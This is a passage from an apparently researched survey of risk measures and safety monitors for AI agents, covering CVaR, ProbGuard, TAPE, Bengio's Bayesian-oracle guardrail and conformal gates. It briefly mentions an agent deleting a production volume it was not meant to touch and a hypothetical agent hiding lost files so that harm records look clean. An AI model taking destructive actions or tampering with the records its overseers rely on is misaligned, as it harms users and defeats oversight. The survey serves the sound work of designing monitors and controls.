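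Ronald Howard and James Matheson dealt with this in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (1972) by using exponential utility, which inflates large losses before averaging them. Converted back into the units of the loss $Z$, the risk is

$$\rho_\gamma(Z)=\frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\gamma Z}\right].$$

This measure is close to the ordinary average when $\gamma$ is near zero and approaches the worst case as $\gamma$ grows. *Monetary Risk Measures*, an online textbook chapter, equivalently expresses it as the highest expected loss across alternative probability distributions, after subtracting from each a penalty for its distance from the planner's own distribution.

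The number $\gamma$ is hard to choose because it does not correspond to anything an operator can observe. With $\gamma=0.001$ the risk of the database plan is $5,399, and with $\gamma=0.0001$ it is $170. The result also depends on scale. If the database were worth $20,000, the risk at $\gamma=0.001$ would nearly triple, to $15,395.

### The average of the worst outcomes

*Value at risk* (VaR) is the smallest threshold that the loss exceeds with probability at most $\alpha$:

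$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z)=\min\{z:\mathbb{P}[Z>z]\le\alpha\}.$$

Value at risk (VaR) is an amount of money, but it ignores severity just as a chance constraint does. Majumdar and Pavone note that $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z)\le 0$ is equivalent to $\mathbb{P}[Z>0]\le\alpha$. In their example, two controllers face three outcomes with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. The first controller's costs are 1, 2 and 3, and the second's are 1, 1.99 and ten billion. At a level of 30%, VaR is 2 for the first controller and 1.99 for the second, so a robot that minimizes VaR chooses the second.

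*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average loss over a chosen fraction of the worst outcomes. In this example, the worst 30% consists of the outcome with a 20% probability and a quarter of the middle outcome's probability. The average loss over this 30% is about 2.67 for the first controller and more than six billion for the second.

CVaR looks awkward to optimize, because the set of worst outcomes changes whenever the plan does. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, removed this difficulty by showing that

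$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\min_{c}\left\{c+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(Z-c)_+\right]\right\}.$$

Here $c$ is a trial threshold, and $(Z-c)_+$ is the amount by which the loss exceeds it, or zero if it does not. For the database plan with $\alpha=5\%$, the expression equals $2,000 at $c=0$ and rises by 80 cents for each dollar added to $c$, so the minimum is $2,000. This matches the average loss over the worst 5% of episodes, which contains the 1% that lose $10,000 and another 4% that lose nothing.

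A planner can search for the best plan and the best $c$ together. If it also replaces the expectation with an average over sampled cases, the problem often becomes a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. The original proof assumes that losses vary continuously. A later paper, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, covers losses that jump between values, as when a database is either lost or not.

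CVaR is never smaller than VaR at the same level. If a plan's CVaR at 1% is at most $500, the probability of losing more than $500 is at most 1%, so a limit on CVaR also enforces a chance constraint.

### What a sensible measure of risk should satisfy

In *Coherent Measures of Risk* (1999), Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues proposed four conditions for risk measures and called measures that satisfy them *coherent*. Majumdar and Pavone explain the conditions with a fictional agency that requires a robot's owner to deposit enough money to cover possible damage. The size of the deposit is the measured risk.

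*Monotonicity* means that if one plan costs no more than another in every outcome, it cannot require a larger deposit. *Translation invariance* means that adding a guaranteed $50 fee raises the deposit by $50. *Positive homogeneity* means that doubling every loss doubles the deposit, a property that exponential utility lacks. *Subadditivity* means that the deposit for two jobs together cannot exceed the sum of their separate deposits.

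VaR satisfies the first three conditions but not subadditivity. Suppose an agent has two independent cleanup jobs, each with a 4% chance of losing $1,000. At a level of 5%, the VaR of each job is $0. The chance that at least one goes wrong is $1-0.96^2$, or 7.84%, so the VaR of the two together is $1,000. A company that approves jobs only when their VaR is $0 could approve each job separately but would reject them as a single job, so someone could get a dangerous task approved by splitting it.

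CVaR does not have this loophole. At 5% it is $800 for each job, because the 4% of episodes with a loss make up four-fifths of the tail. For both jobs together it is $1,032, well below the sum of $1,600.

A popular risk measure in robotics, the average cost plus the variance, violates monotonicity, even though that requirement seems obvious. Majumdar and Pavone compare one controller with equally likely costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another with equally likely costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first controller's cost is never higher, but it gets a worse score, 3.75 against about 3.44, because the second's costs vary less.

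Coherence also gives some protection against a wrong probability model, because every coherent measure equals the highest expected loss over some set of probability distributions. For CVaR at 5%, the set includes every distribution that makes no outcome more than 20 times as likely as the planner's model does. If the planner puts the chance of losing the database at 1% but the true chance is 20%, the true expected loss is $2,000, which equals the CVaR the planner computed using 1%.

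Majumdar and Pavone add two conditions, which CVaR also meets. The first is that combining jobs whose losses always rise and fall together does not reduce the total deposit. The second is that plans with the same distribution of losses require the same deposit. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, had already replaced VaR with CVaR in its market risk guidelines in 2014.

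### Plans that an agent abandons halfway

Coherence concerns a single assessment, but an agent that works step by step can assess the same plan several times, and its CVaR assessments can conflict. Suppose the storage agent will read a folder's access log before deleting the folder. In 90% of episodes the log shows no recent use, and deletion is harmless. In the other 10% it shows recent use, and deletion then has a 5% chance of destroying records worth $10,000. The agent could avoid that risk by buying more storage for $2,000. The operator allows a CVaR of at most $2,000 at a level of 5%.

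| When the log shows recent use | CVaR before reading the log | CVaR after reading it |
|---|---|---|
| Delete anyway | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Buy storage | $2,000 | $2,000 |

Before reading the log, the agent calculates that deleting anyway would destroy the records in only 0.5% of episodes. That is a tenth of the worst 5%, so the CVaR is $1,000, which is within the limit and better than buying storage. If the log then shows recent use, the records are lost in all of the worst 5% of the remaining possibilities. The CVaR rises to $10,000, and the agent rejects its original plan.

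Before reading the log, the agent knew that the log might show recent use, and it had ranked its two responses to that case. Becoming more careful after bad news is reasonable, but here the ranking reversed although nothing unforeseen happened. So the agent approved a plan that it was never going to carry out, and in a longer task it might stop with half the files moved. Ranking by expected cost avoids this problem, because deleting has the lower expected cost both before and after the agent reads the log.

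*Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024) states the principle that CVaR violates here. If two courses of action are identical up to some time, and the first is at least as favorable from then on, the first should not count as riskier at the start. Majumdar and Pavone also show the reverse contradiction, in which a plan can be too risky under the measure at the start but acceptable in every state that could follow.

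Their remedy is a *nested* risk measure, which works backward from the end of the plan and applies the measure again at each step:

$$\rho_0\bigl(Z_1+\rho_1(Z_2+\rho_2(Z_3+\cdots))\bigr).$$

Here $Z_t$ is the cost at step $t$, and $\rho_t$ measures risk using the information available at that step. In the example, the inner step gives deletion a risk of $10,000 if the log shows recent use and zero otherwise. The outer step then averages the worst 5% of those values and again gets $10,000. Buying storage costs $2,000, so the agent plans from the start to do what it would choose later.

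Majumdar and Pavone recommend nested measures but concede that people find them hard to interpret. The $10,000 is the average over the worst 5% of the worst 5%, or the worst 0.25% of all episodes, while the average over the worst 5% of episodes is still $1,000. With three steps the measure can depend on the worst 0.0125%, so using it over a long task can come close to planning for the worst case. Exponential utility gives the same answer whether or not the planner nests it, which is a strong point in its favor, but the planner still has to choose $\gamma$.

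### Risk along a chain of agents

Developers often divide a task among specialized agents and can choose between several agents for each part. In *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions*, Shabadi and Alur (2025) studied how to choose the combination with the smallest tail risk. They represent the choices as an *agent graph*, in which each edge is an agent and each path from start to finish is a sequence of agents that can do the whole task. In one example, a system must plot a country's literacy rate over five decades. One path uses an agent to retrieve UNESCO data and another to write the plotting script. A second path does the same with World Bank data.

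Each agent has a loss that measures how badly it violates a requirement, such as how much information it makes up. The loss of a path is the largest loss of any agent on it. Most earlier work added losses up, which makes sense for money or fuel but less sense for a drone whose loss depends on how close it comes to an obstacle. If a drone passes one wall at 50 cm and another at 60 cm, it has come within 50 cm of a wall, and adding the two distances doesn't measure its safety. A sum would be better for lost files, because under the maximum, losing ten folders counts as no worse than losing one.

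Taking the maximum also makes the calculation easier. If each agent has a share $\alpha_i$ of the risk budget, and the shares add up to $\alpha$, the union bound gives

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha[\max(R_1,\dots,R_m)]\le\max_i\mathrm{VaR}_{\alpha_i}[R_i],$$

where $R_i$ is the loss of agent $i$. The problem is then a form of risk allocation. The algorithm, BucketedVaR, cuts the budget into small equal units and works through the graph from the start. At each point, and for each amount of budget spent so far, it keeps only the best path found. To extend a path, it runs the next agent on sampled inputs and tries every division of the budget between that agent and the earlier ones. The running time grows with the square of the number of points in the graph, while the number of paths can grow exponentially. Averaging the results for smaller budgets also gives an approximate CVaR.

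Given enough samples, the estimate is at least the true value at risk (VaR) of the chosen path, even if the agents' failures are related. If the losses are independent, the estimate is also close to the best path's VaR. With a 10% budget, the algorithm behaves at worst as if the budget were 9.5%.

Shabadi and Alur tested the algorithm on simulated navigation, robot manipulation and carrying boxes on limited battery power. It chose the same path as an exhaustive search every time, and its estimates were within a couple of percentage points of the intended quantile. In a building with 16 rooms, it divided a 10% budget among eight agents in shares from zero to 2.3%. The estimates stayed accurate for chains of up to 40 agents. In an artificial test with correlated losses, they remained reasonable up to a correlation of 0.5 and broke down at full correlation.

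The agents in these experiments were all controllers trained by reinforcement learning, not language models. Shabadi and Alur acknowledge that scoring a language-model agent's loss may require human annotators or another model as a judge, which can be expensive and noisy. Strong correlation also seems more likely among language-model agents, since several may run on the same underlying model and misread the same kinds of input.

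### Training language models under cost and tail limits

Another group of researchers builds the limit into training, so that the model needs no planner when it runs. Their starting point is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and the language model learns to produce responses with a high predicted reward. Josef Dai and colleagues turned this into a constrained problem in *Safe RLHF* (2023). They trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, and maximized average helpfulness subject to a limit on average harm. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes the objective as

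$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)-\lambda\,(c(x,y)-d)\right],$$

where $r$ and $c$ are the helpfulness and harm scores of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The multiplier $\lambda$ rises while average harm is above the limit $d$ and falls when it is below. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains why the limit applies to the average: requiring every possible response to stay below it is hard to do with a neural network.

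*SafeDojo* (2026) uses the same kind of multiplier to train models that control robots from images and instructions, using a learned simulator instead of the real world. The simulator matters because, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy can violate its constraint while the multiplier is still adjusting.

A limit on average harm still allows many harmless responses to offset a few terrible ones. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the whole distribution of harm scores with that of the model before safety training, and can use CVaR weights to give the worst scores more influence. In tests on a language model with three billion parameters, the paper's harm model classed 55% of the original model's responses as safe, 93% after Safe RLHF and 97% after training with CVaR weights. The CVaR version's worst responses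 were less harmful than those of the Safe RLHF version, but its responses were more harmful on average and less helpful.

On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, a separate model judged the CVaR version less harmful than Safe RLHF in 28.6% of comparisons and more harmful in 24.9%. That lead is smaller than the variation between training runs. The method is also guaranteed to reduce tail risk only if no part of the distribution gets worse, because its constraint adds up the parts where the new model does better and leaves out the parts where it does worse.

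In 2024, Sapana Chaudhary and colleagues trained language models directly on CVaR, but each model had a fixed tail fraction. Liu, Wu and colleagues trained one model that takes the fraction as an input (*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, 2026). They used Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, with a second network that learns the threshold $c$ for each prompt and fraction. They trained at fractions from 10% to 90% and tested at values in between. The table gives harmlessness scores for a very small model (70 million parameters), where higher is better.

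| Model | Average over the worst 20% | Average over the worst 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | −2.83 | −2.38 |
| Original model, with the risk level stated in the prompt | 0.98 | 1.63 |
| Trained only on the worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Trained only on the worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Adjustable model | 8.54 | 9.19 |

Training on something close to the average left the tail much worse, and asking for caution in the prompt helped little. But on this task, the model trained only on the worst 10% was almost as good as the adjustable one at both levels. Adjustability mattered more for writing positive film reviews, where the most cautious model scored 0.79 at the 80% level and the adjustable one scored 0.90.

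These experiments score single responses rather than the actions of an agent that might delete a database, and their 10% tail includes much more than rare catastrophes. The objective also takes the worst responses to each prompt and then averages over prompts, so a rare prompt that always leads to disaster can still have little effect on the average. Liu and colleagues write that there is no generally accepted way to choose the tail fraction, and that someone could misuse the setting to make a model less cautious.

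### Why some planners keep the probability limit

The database plan has a higher CVaR than the file plan only because someone valued the database at $10,000. Majumdar and Pavone begin by assuming that every cost can be expressed in money. An engineer can estimate the cost of rebuilding a database, but it is much harder to put a price on leaking a patient's medical history. If the estimate is ten times too low, the CVaR will be too, whereas the probability of a leak doesn't depend on the estimate. The scores used in language-model training are even harder to interpret. Chittepu and colleagues set the harm limit for their Safe RLHF comparison at −10 on a scale learned from human comparisons, and nobody can convert that number into an amount of damage.

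Estimating CVaR also requires data on rare, severe losses. With 1,000 recorded episodes, an estimate of CVaR at 1% averages only the ten worst. Suppose one episode in 10,000 causes a loss of $1 million. That possibility alone adds $10,000 to the CVaR, but such a loss has a 90% chance of appearing in none of the 1,000 records. By contrast, one more very large loss barely changes a count of violations, which is one reason banks continued to favor VaR after its theoretical faults were well known.

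The same shortage affects training. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that ordinary sampling may seldom produce the worst outputs, so the model gets little training in avoiding them. Its method learns to generate bad outputs more often during training. That helps only if the scoring model rates them as bad.

An operator can partly account for severity by setting a separate chance constraint for each class of damage. If the limit is 1% for damage to replaceable files and 0.01% for damage to databases, the agent may carry out the file plan but not the database plan, and nobody has to decide how many files a database is worth. However, checking a limit as small as 0.01% takes a lot of data.

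## Probability models of language-model agents

A rover's planner takes its probabilities from physics and hardware tests. An agent that works through files, web pages and messages also needs probabilities for hidden facts about its environment, for how people and websites will respond, and for its own next actions. The effects of its commands are often easier to predict. For example, the command that wiped PocketOS's volume worked as deletion commands normally do, but the agent did not know that the volume held live data.

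Some researchers think such a model is feasible. A developer can run a software agent hundreds of times in a copy of its environment, which nobody can do with a Mars landing. The model also needs to describe only the conditions that tend to come before harm, not the whole environment. And language models have learned a lot about what commands do and how people react to them, so they may be able to make some of the predictions themselves.

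### Learning a chain from past runs

Wang and Sun (2025) argue in *Pro2Guard* that ordinary safety rules react too late. For example, a household robot might pick up a metal knife, put it in a microwave and turn the microwave on. Each action looks harmless by itself, and a rule against the final state catches the problem only when it is about to happen. Their monitor, since renamed ProbGuard, is meant to predict such problems earlier.

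The developer first collects *traces*, which are records of the states an agent passed through in runs with randomly chosen tasks and surroundings. The developer then chooses *predicates*, which are yes-or-no questions about the state, such as whether a fork is in the microwave and whether the microwave is on. All states with the same answers count as one *abstract state*, so $k$ predicates give $2^k$ abstract states, minus any that the developer rules out as impossible.

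A program then counts how often each abstract state follows each other one and builds a *Markov chain*, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current state. If $C_{ij}$ is the number of recorded moves from state $i$ to state $j$, the estimated probability of that move is

$$P_{ij}=\frac{C_{ij}+a}{\sum_{k}(C_{ik}+a)},$$

where the sum covers the moves that the developer considers possible. The small constant $a$ is called *Laplace smoothing*. Without it, a possible move that happened not to occur in the traces would get a probability of zero.

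The probability $h_i$ of ever reaching an unsafe state from state $i$ satisfies $h_i=\sum_j P_{ij}h_j$, with $h=1$ for unsafe states and $h=0$ once the task is over. This probability is the execution risk if the agent keeps behaving as it did in the traces.

In Wang and Sun's example, someone tells the robot to heat a fork in the microwave. The chain's estimated risk is 0.04 at the start and 0.34 once the fork is inside. With a limit of 0.05, ProbGuard intervenes when the fork goes in, two steps before the unsafe state. It can stop the agent, consult the user, or carry out a preset action such as slowing a car. It can also give the language model a description of the abstract state and the estimated risk, and prompt it to reconsider. Because the chain includes states but not actions, ProbGuard can monitor the agent and predict where it is heading, but can't compare alternative actions as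 a planner would.

ProbGuard has a *probably approximately correct* guarantee, which means that with probability at least $1-\delta$, the computed risk is within $\varepsilon$ of the true risk. In Wang and Sun's example, with ten abstract states, $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=0.01$, each state needs about 1,087 recorded moves out of it. An error of five percentage points is large next to a risk budget of 1%. Reducing the error to one point would take about 25,000 moves per state by the same formula. The proof in the newest version adds another factor because small errors in single moves can build up along a chain.

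The experiments in that version use only 30 traces per scenario, so rarely visited states probably fall well short of these counts. For such states, the smoothing constant $a$ matters a great deal. Suppose the agent has left a state 30 times, three moves are possible, and the unsafe one has never occurred. The chain gives the unsafe move a probability of 3% with $a=1$ and 0.3% with $a=0.1$. A 1% limit would therefore stop the agent with $a=1$ but not with $a=0.1$, even though the evidence is the same.

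### Fewer accidents and fewer finished tasks

In the paper's main result, on simulated household tasks, ProbGuard stopped the agent when the predicted risk reached 10%. This prevented 93.6% of the unsafe outcomes that occurred without a monitor, but the agent completed only 17.54% as many tasks as it did without one. When ProbGuard prompted the agent to reflect instead, it prevented 65.37% of unsafe outcomes and the agent completed 80.4% as many tasks, relative to the same baseline. The newest version of the paper reports the same underlying rates.

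| Monitor | Runs that became unsafe | Runs that completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| AgentSpec (fixed rules) | 19.79% | 59.38% |
| ProbGuard, stop at 10% risk | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| ProbGuard, stop at 50% risk | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| ProbGuard, reflect at 10% risk | 14.07% | 47.74% |

AgentSpec, an earlier system of fixed rules by some of the same researchers, halved the number of unsafe runs without reducing the number of completed tasks. ProbGuard with a 50% threshold had more unsafe runs and fewer completed tasks than AgentSpec. It was safer than AgentSpec only at low thresholds, where the agent completed far fewer tasks. Some of that drop may be desirable, because some tasks, such as heating a fork in a microwave, can't be completed safely.

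In seven simulated scenarios where a self-driving car broke a traffic law or crashed, the monitor predicted every violation at a 30% threshold, between 0.77 and 38.66 seconds ahead, but only one at 70%. For one of these scenarios, a left turn at an intersection, the chain gives a 42% chance of collision when the car is moving with a clear road ahead, 47% when it has almost stopped with a clear road, and 57% when it is moving towards a vehicle with the right of way. A 30% threshold raises the alarm in all three states, so its warning 24 seconds before the crash is of little use. A 50% threshold raises it only in the third state, 1.76 seconds before the crash.

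The newest version of the paper, in which the threshold is a minimum probability of staying safe, also reports false alarms. It gives a warning 15.84 seconds ahead with no false alarms, but stricter thresholds raise the false-alarm rate to 75% and then 100%. So the chain can distinguish dangerous from safe driving, but only at some thresholds.

Neither set of tests involves an agent that edits files or sends email. Wang and Sun left such agents out of the original study because the available benchmarks fix the user's goals and limit how much the environment varies, which in their view makes violations easier to predict. Violations may be easier to predict on those benchmarks, but it is much less clear that they would be on a company's servers.

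### What the abstract states leave out

The chain can include only predicates that somebody thought of. For the PocketOS agent, a careful developer might have chosen "the task concerns staging" and "a backup exists". Both were true just before the deletion, but neither covers where the backups were stored or what the token could do. More traces would not have helped, because the chain would have mapped the new situation to a familiar state and given it that state's risk.

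Wang and Sun's guarantee concerns the distance between the estimated chain and a true chain over the same abstract states. They acknowledge that it does not cover a bad abstraction. If an abstract state groups forgotten test output with payroll records, the estimate can converge to the average risk of the two, which is inaccurate for both.

They also acknowledge that the Markov assumption can fail. Suppose an agent that gets an "access denied" message responds with a destructive command 1% of the time on its first attempt and 20% of the time on its third. If 90 of 100 recorded visits to this state are first attempts and ten are third attempts, the Markov chain assigns all of them a risk of 2.9%. A monitor with a 5% limit never intervenes, although the risk on third attempts is four times that limit.

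A developer can restore some history by adding predicates. In the driving tests, one predicate records whether the car has broken the law in the last 100 time frames. But each added predicate can double the number of abstract states, and the developer needs data for every state. Twenty predicates allow about a million states. Wang and Sun keep the chains small by learning a separate one for each task or environment. This also distinguishes a robot heating a fork from one clearing the table, but it leaves a new task without a chain.

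The transition probabilities also depend on the agent's policy, so a new model or a reworded system prompt changes them even if the environment stays the same. The developer then has to collect traces again or rely on figures that describe a different agent. The monitor's own warnings change the probabilities too. If the traces came from runs without a monitor, they don't record how the agent behaves after ProbGuard prompts it to reflect, so the next risk estimate may be too high or too low.

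### Planning around mistakes that cannot be undone

A system can have the language model predict transitions for the task at hand instead of learning them from past runs. *TAPE* (Jeong, Kim and Lee, 2026) does this for tasks where one wrong step makes success impossible. Its main example is Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares but can't pull them, so a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there.

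They distinguish two sources of failure. A *planning error* occurs when the agent intends an action from which the goal is no longer reachable. A *sampling error* occurs when the random generation of text produces an action other than the intended one. If these happen with probabilities $\epsilon_p$ and $\epsilon_s$ at each step, the probability that the goal is still reachable after a step is

$$q=(1-\epsilon_p)(1-\epsilon_s\delta_b)+\epsilon_p\epsilon_s\delta_r.$$

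Here $\delta_b$ is the chance that a sampling error ruins a good plan and $\delta_r$ the chance that it rescues a bad one. A task of $T$ steps succeeds with probability at most $q^T$. If the planning error rate is 5%, the sampling error rate is 2%, $\delta_b=0.5$ and $\delta_r=0$, then $q$ is about 94%, and a ten-step task succeeds at most 54% of the time.

TAPE addresses both errors. The language model writes several complete plans and combines them into a graph by merging states that represent the same situation. It also predicts the reward of each state and how much of the agent's budget (time, money or steps) each action will use. An integer linear programming solver then finds the path with the highest predicted reward that fits the remaining budget. To carry out the path, TAPE restricts the model's output to the chosen tool call. If the result differs from the prediction, TAPE builds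 a new graph and plans again.

Jeong and colleagues compared the method with two common agent designs, using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025. ReAct alternates between reasoning and acting, and Plan-and-Act writes one plan in advance and keeps it in the prompt. To leave little room for mistakes in Sokoban, they allowed only two steps more than the shortest solution.

| Method | Planning errors | Sampling errors | Puzzles solved |
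|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 50.7% | 8.3% | 5% |
| Plan-and-Act | 47.7% | 4.7% | 17% |
| TAPE | 36.7% | 0% | 46% |

Similar tests covered text-based household tasks, questions that require several searches, and arithmetic with a choice between fast, unreliable tools and slow, reliable ones. TAPE raised the success rate on the hard versions of the tasks by an average of 21 percentage points.

In theory, the gain should be larger. If the graph offers $d$ different actions at a step and their errors are independent, a perfect solver fails only when all of them are bad, which has probability $\epsilon_p^d$. Two independent candidates would have cut Sokoban's planning errors from 50.7% to about 26%, but TAPE reduced them only to 36.7%. The same model writes all the plans and builds the graph, so it may well repeat a misjudgment in each plan. Going from four plans to eight lowered the success rate,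 and Jeong and colleagues attribute this to the model's difficulty in keeping a larger graph consistent.

Success also fell only slightly, from 46% to 42%, when the language model chose the path instead of the exact solver, and that difference is within the margin of error. Removing the restriction on output lowered success to 36%, and removing replanning lowered it to 38%. Much of the benefit seems to come from following the plan and noticing when the world does not match it, neither of which requires a good probability model.

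TAPE's definition of an irrecoverable mistake also leaves out harm that doesn't block the goal. An action is *viable* if the agent can still reach the goal afterwards. For the storage agent, deleting the payroll folder is viable and even helps by freeing space. The deletion would count against a plan only if someone had included lost files in the cost or the definition of failure, and the language model predicted the loss. TAPE compares predicted costs with a budget but doesn't compute the probability that a plan will break a constraint.

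### The worst hypothesis that remains plausible

ProbGuard and TAPE each use one model at a time and treat it as correct until something contradicts it. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, start with many models, or *theories*, and assume that nobody knows which is right. They compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is correct. The correct member may be outvoted, so the committee instead adopts the highest estimate of harm that any member gives, which can't underestimate the danger. The method ignores theories that fit the evidence too badly.

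Each theory $i$ starts with a prior probability $P(i)$, and Bayes' rule updates it after each observation. The method ranks the theories from most to least probable. A theory belongs to the plausible set $I_t^{\alpha}$ if its own probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of itself and all the theories above it. Let $r_i(x)$ be the probability of harm that theory $i$ gives for a proposed action $x$, in light of everything observed up to step $t$, and let $i^*$ be the true theory. If $\alpha<\delta P(i^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, at every step and for every action,

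$$r_{i^*}(x)\le\max_{i\in I_t^{\alpha}} r_i(x).$$

The true probability of harm is no higher than the highest estimate from any theory that is still plausible. A guardrail can therefore reject any action for which that estimate exceeds the limit.

The proof relies on the fact that, under Bayesian updating, the true theory's probability has at most a $\delta$ chance of *ever* falling below $\delta$ times its prior. A theory above that level always stays in the plausible set, because the combined probability of the theories ranked above it can't exceed 1.

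The theorem requires a finite or countably infinite list of theories that includes the true one with a prior above zero. Every theory must give a probability of harm, and the updated probabilities must be computable. The observations don't have to be independent, and the agent doesn't have to see a state that captures all relevant history, so the theorem avoids ProbGuard's Markov assumption. For independent observations from a fixed distribution, Bengio and colleagues prove a simpler bound that uses only the theory with the highest product of plausibility and predicted harm. This bound holds after enough observations, but the proof doesn't determine how many.

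Suppose the storage agent has three theories about a folder.

| Theory | Probability after the evidence | Chance that deletion does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten test output | 90% | 0.1% |
| Files that a program reads every quarter | 8% | 50% |
| The only copy of legal records | 2% | 100% |

The average risk is about 6%. With $\alpha=0.01$, all three theories are plausible and the bound is 100%. With $\alpha=0.05$, only the first two are plausible and the bound is 50%. With $\alpha=0.1$, only the first is plausible and the supposedly cautious bound is 0.1%, far below the average risk.

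Under the theorem, a safe $\alpha$ can be discouragingly small. If the true theory had a prior of one in a thousand and the bound is to hold with 99% probability, $\alpha$ must be below 0.00001. Nearly every listed theory then stays in the set, including some that predict disaster from ordinary actions. The developer also has to guess the prior of the true theory without knowing which theory that is.

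A small experiment shows the same tension. An agent chooses among ten slot machines for up to 25 rounds, and a machine explodes and ends the game if it pays out too much. The payouts have 1,024 possible settings, which the agent learns about as it plays. The guardrail rejected almost every action when $\alpha$ was near zero, but it rejected few when $\alpha$ was near one, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did sometimes a little better and sometimes a little worse than a guardrail that used the average risk. The experiment therefore doesn't show that using the worst plausible theory is better than using the average, and the case for doing so rests on the theorem.

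Bengio and colleagues also discuss two theories, one that predicts when harm occurs and one that predicts when someone *records* harm. Ordinary data cannot distinguish them because they make identical predictions while the records are accurate, so an agent that hides lost files might look safe. A small enough $\alpha$ keeps both theories in the plausible set. If the true theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can then block the first attempt.

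Requiring the list to contain the true theory creates a problem like the one with predicates. If nobody anticipated a hazard, the theory that includes it will be missing from the list, just as the question about it was missing before. With independent data, the probability still concentrates on the theories that best predict the observations, but a theory can predict everyday observations very well and be wrong about a rare disaster.

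### Work since the oracle proposal

The 2024 paper ends with six open problems, including how to limit excessive caution, how to compute the probabilities, and how to stop an agent from finding loopholes in a learned risk estimator. To limit excessive caution, it suggests a mentor who demonstrates harmless behavior. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) develops a related design, in which a Bayesian agent hands control to a trusted mentor when its uncertainty makes further optimization risky. The agent's average reward eventually matches or exceeds that of the best mentor. The 2026 paper also proves that the agent's own optimizing policy does not cause any given event with a simple description until a mentor has caused one. The agent uses a universal prior, which no computer can evaluate exactly, and the paper leaves computable approximations to future work.

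Bengio has made the guardrail a central aim of LawZero, where he is scientific director. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that predicts but has no goals of its own. It would estimate the probability that another AI's proposed action leads to harm and block the action if that probability exceeds a threshold. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compares the Scientist AI to a psychologist who can study a sociopath without acting like one. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, LawZero's immediate goal is a tool that companies can attach to existing models.

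Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give the fullest version in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their predictor learns from statements that keep facts apart from claims, so a sentence on a web page is recorded as something someone wrote, not as a fact. Its training never rewards a prediction for what happens after people act on it. They prove that this training is unlikely to produce a predictor that causes serious harm by understating risks in a coordinated way, assuming that such predictors are rare to begin with and that nothing in the training favors them.

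The guardrail in this design uses the predictor's estimate of the average over theories and no longer looks for the worst plausible theory. It compares the odds of harm if the system gives an answer with the odds if it withholds one. This accounts for the risks of doing nothing, as with the storage agent's full disk. But a limit on the *increase* in odds is not a risk budget, because the same tenfold increase can be a negligible rise in risk from 0.0001% to 0.001% or a significant one from 1% to about 9%.

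No finished algorithm yet exists for sorting facts from claims. The proof also holds only relative to what the data support, which may differ from what is true. Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. If nothing in the data suggests that a token for managing web domains can also delete a production volume, an honest predictor may still rate the deletion as safe.

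## Calibrated gates that stop risky actions

The methods in the previous section all need a model of what an agent's actions may lead to, whether a chain of states, a list of theories or a trained predictor. Another group of researchers thinks such a model is unnecessary. They put a gate between the agent and its tools, give each proposed action a risk score, and use past cases with known outcomes to choose the score at which the gate stops an action. The guarantee holds even if the scores are poor, because it comes from the past cases.

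Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, argue for calibrating decisions directly, with no assumptions about how the world works. In one example, a robot crosses a busy area using unreliable predictions of where pedestrians will walk, and a single setting controls how far it stays from them. After each step, the robot becomes a little more cautious if its loss was above the target and a little bolder if it was below. In the long run, its average loss is no higher than the target, even if an adversary chooses where people walk, provided that some cautious setting reliably becomes safe within a few steps.

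The robot has to find out its loss after every decision, though, and it becomes more cautious only after something has gone wrong. An agent that can delete a database needs a good threshold before it starts. For such situations, Lekeufack and colleagues use *conformal risk control* to choose the threshold from a fixed collection of past cases.

### How conformal risk control sets the threshold

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, developed the method for any loss that can only fall as a system becomes more cautious. Applied to the storage agent, it starts with $n$ past actions that the agent proposed. Someone has to label each one, with $h_i=1$ if running action $i$ did harm or would have, and $h_i=0$ otherwise. Each action also has a risk score $s_i$, and the gate runs an action if its score is below a threshold $\tau$. The loss is

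$$L_i(\tau)=h_i\cdot\mathbf{1}[s_i<\tau],$$

which is 1 if the action is harmful and the gate lets it run, and 0 in every other case. With a risk budget of $\alpha$, the rule is to choose the highest $\tau$ for which

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_i(\tau)+1\right)\le\alpha .$$

The outcome of the next action is not yet known, so the rule adds 1 to cover the worst case, in which the action is harmful and gets through.

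Suppose the engineer has 999 labeled actions and a budget of 0.01. If $k$ harmful actions get through, the left side is $(k+1)/1000$, so $k$ can be at most nine. The engineer sorts the harmful actions by score and sets the threshold at the tenth-lowest, which lets the nine below it run. If the data contain fewer than ten harmful actions, the gate lets everything run. With only 99 labeled actions, no harmful action may get through. With fewer than 99, the added 1 is enough to push the left side over the budget even when $k$ is zero, so the gate has to stop everything.

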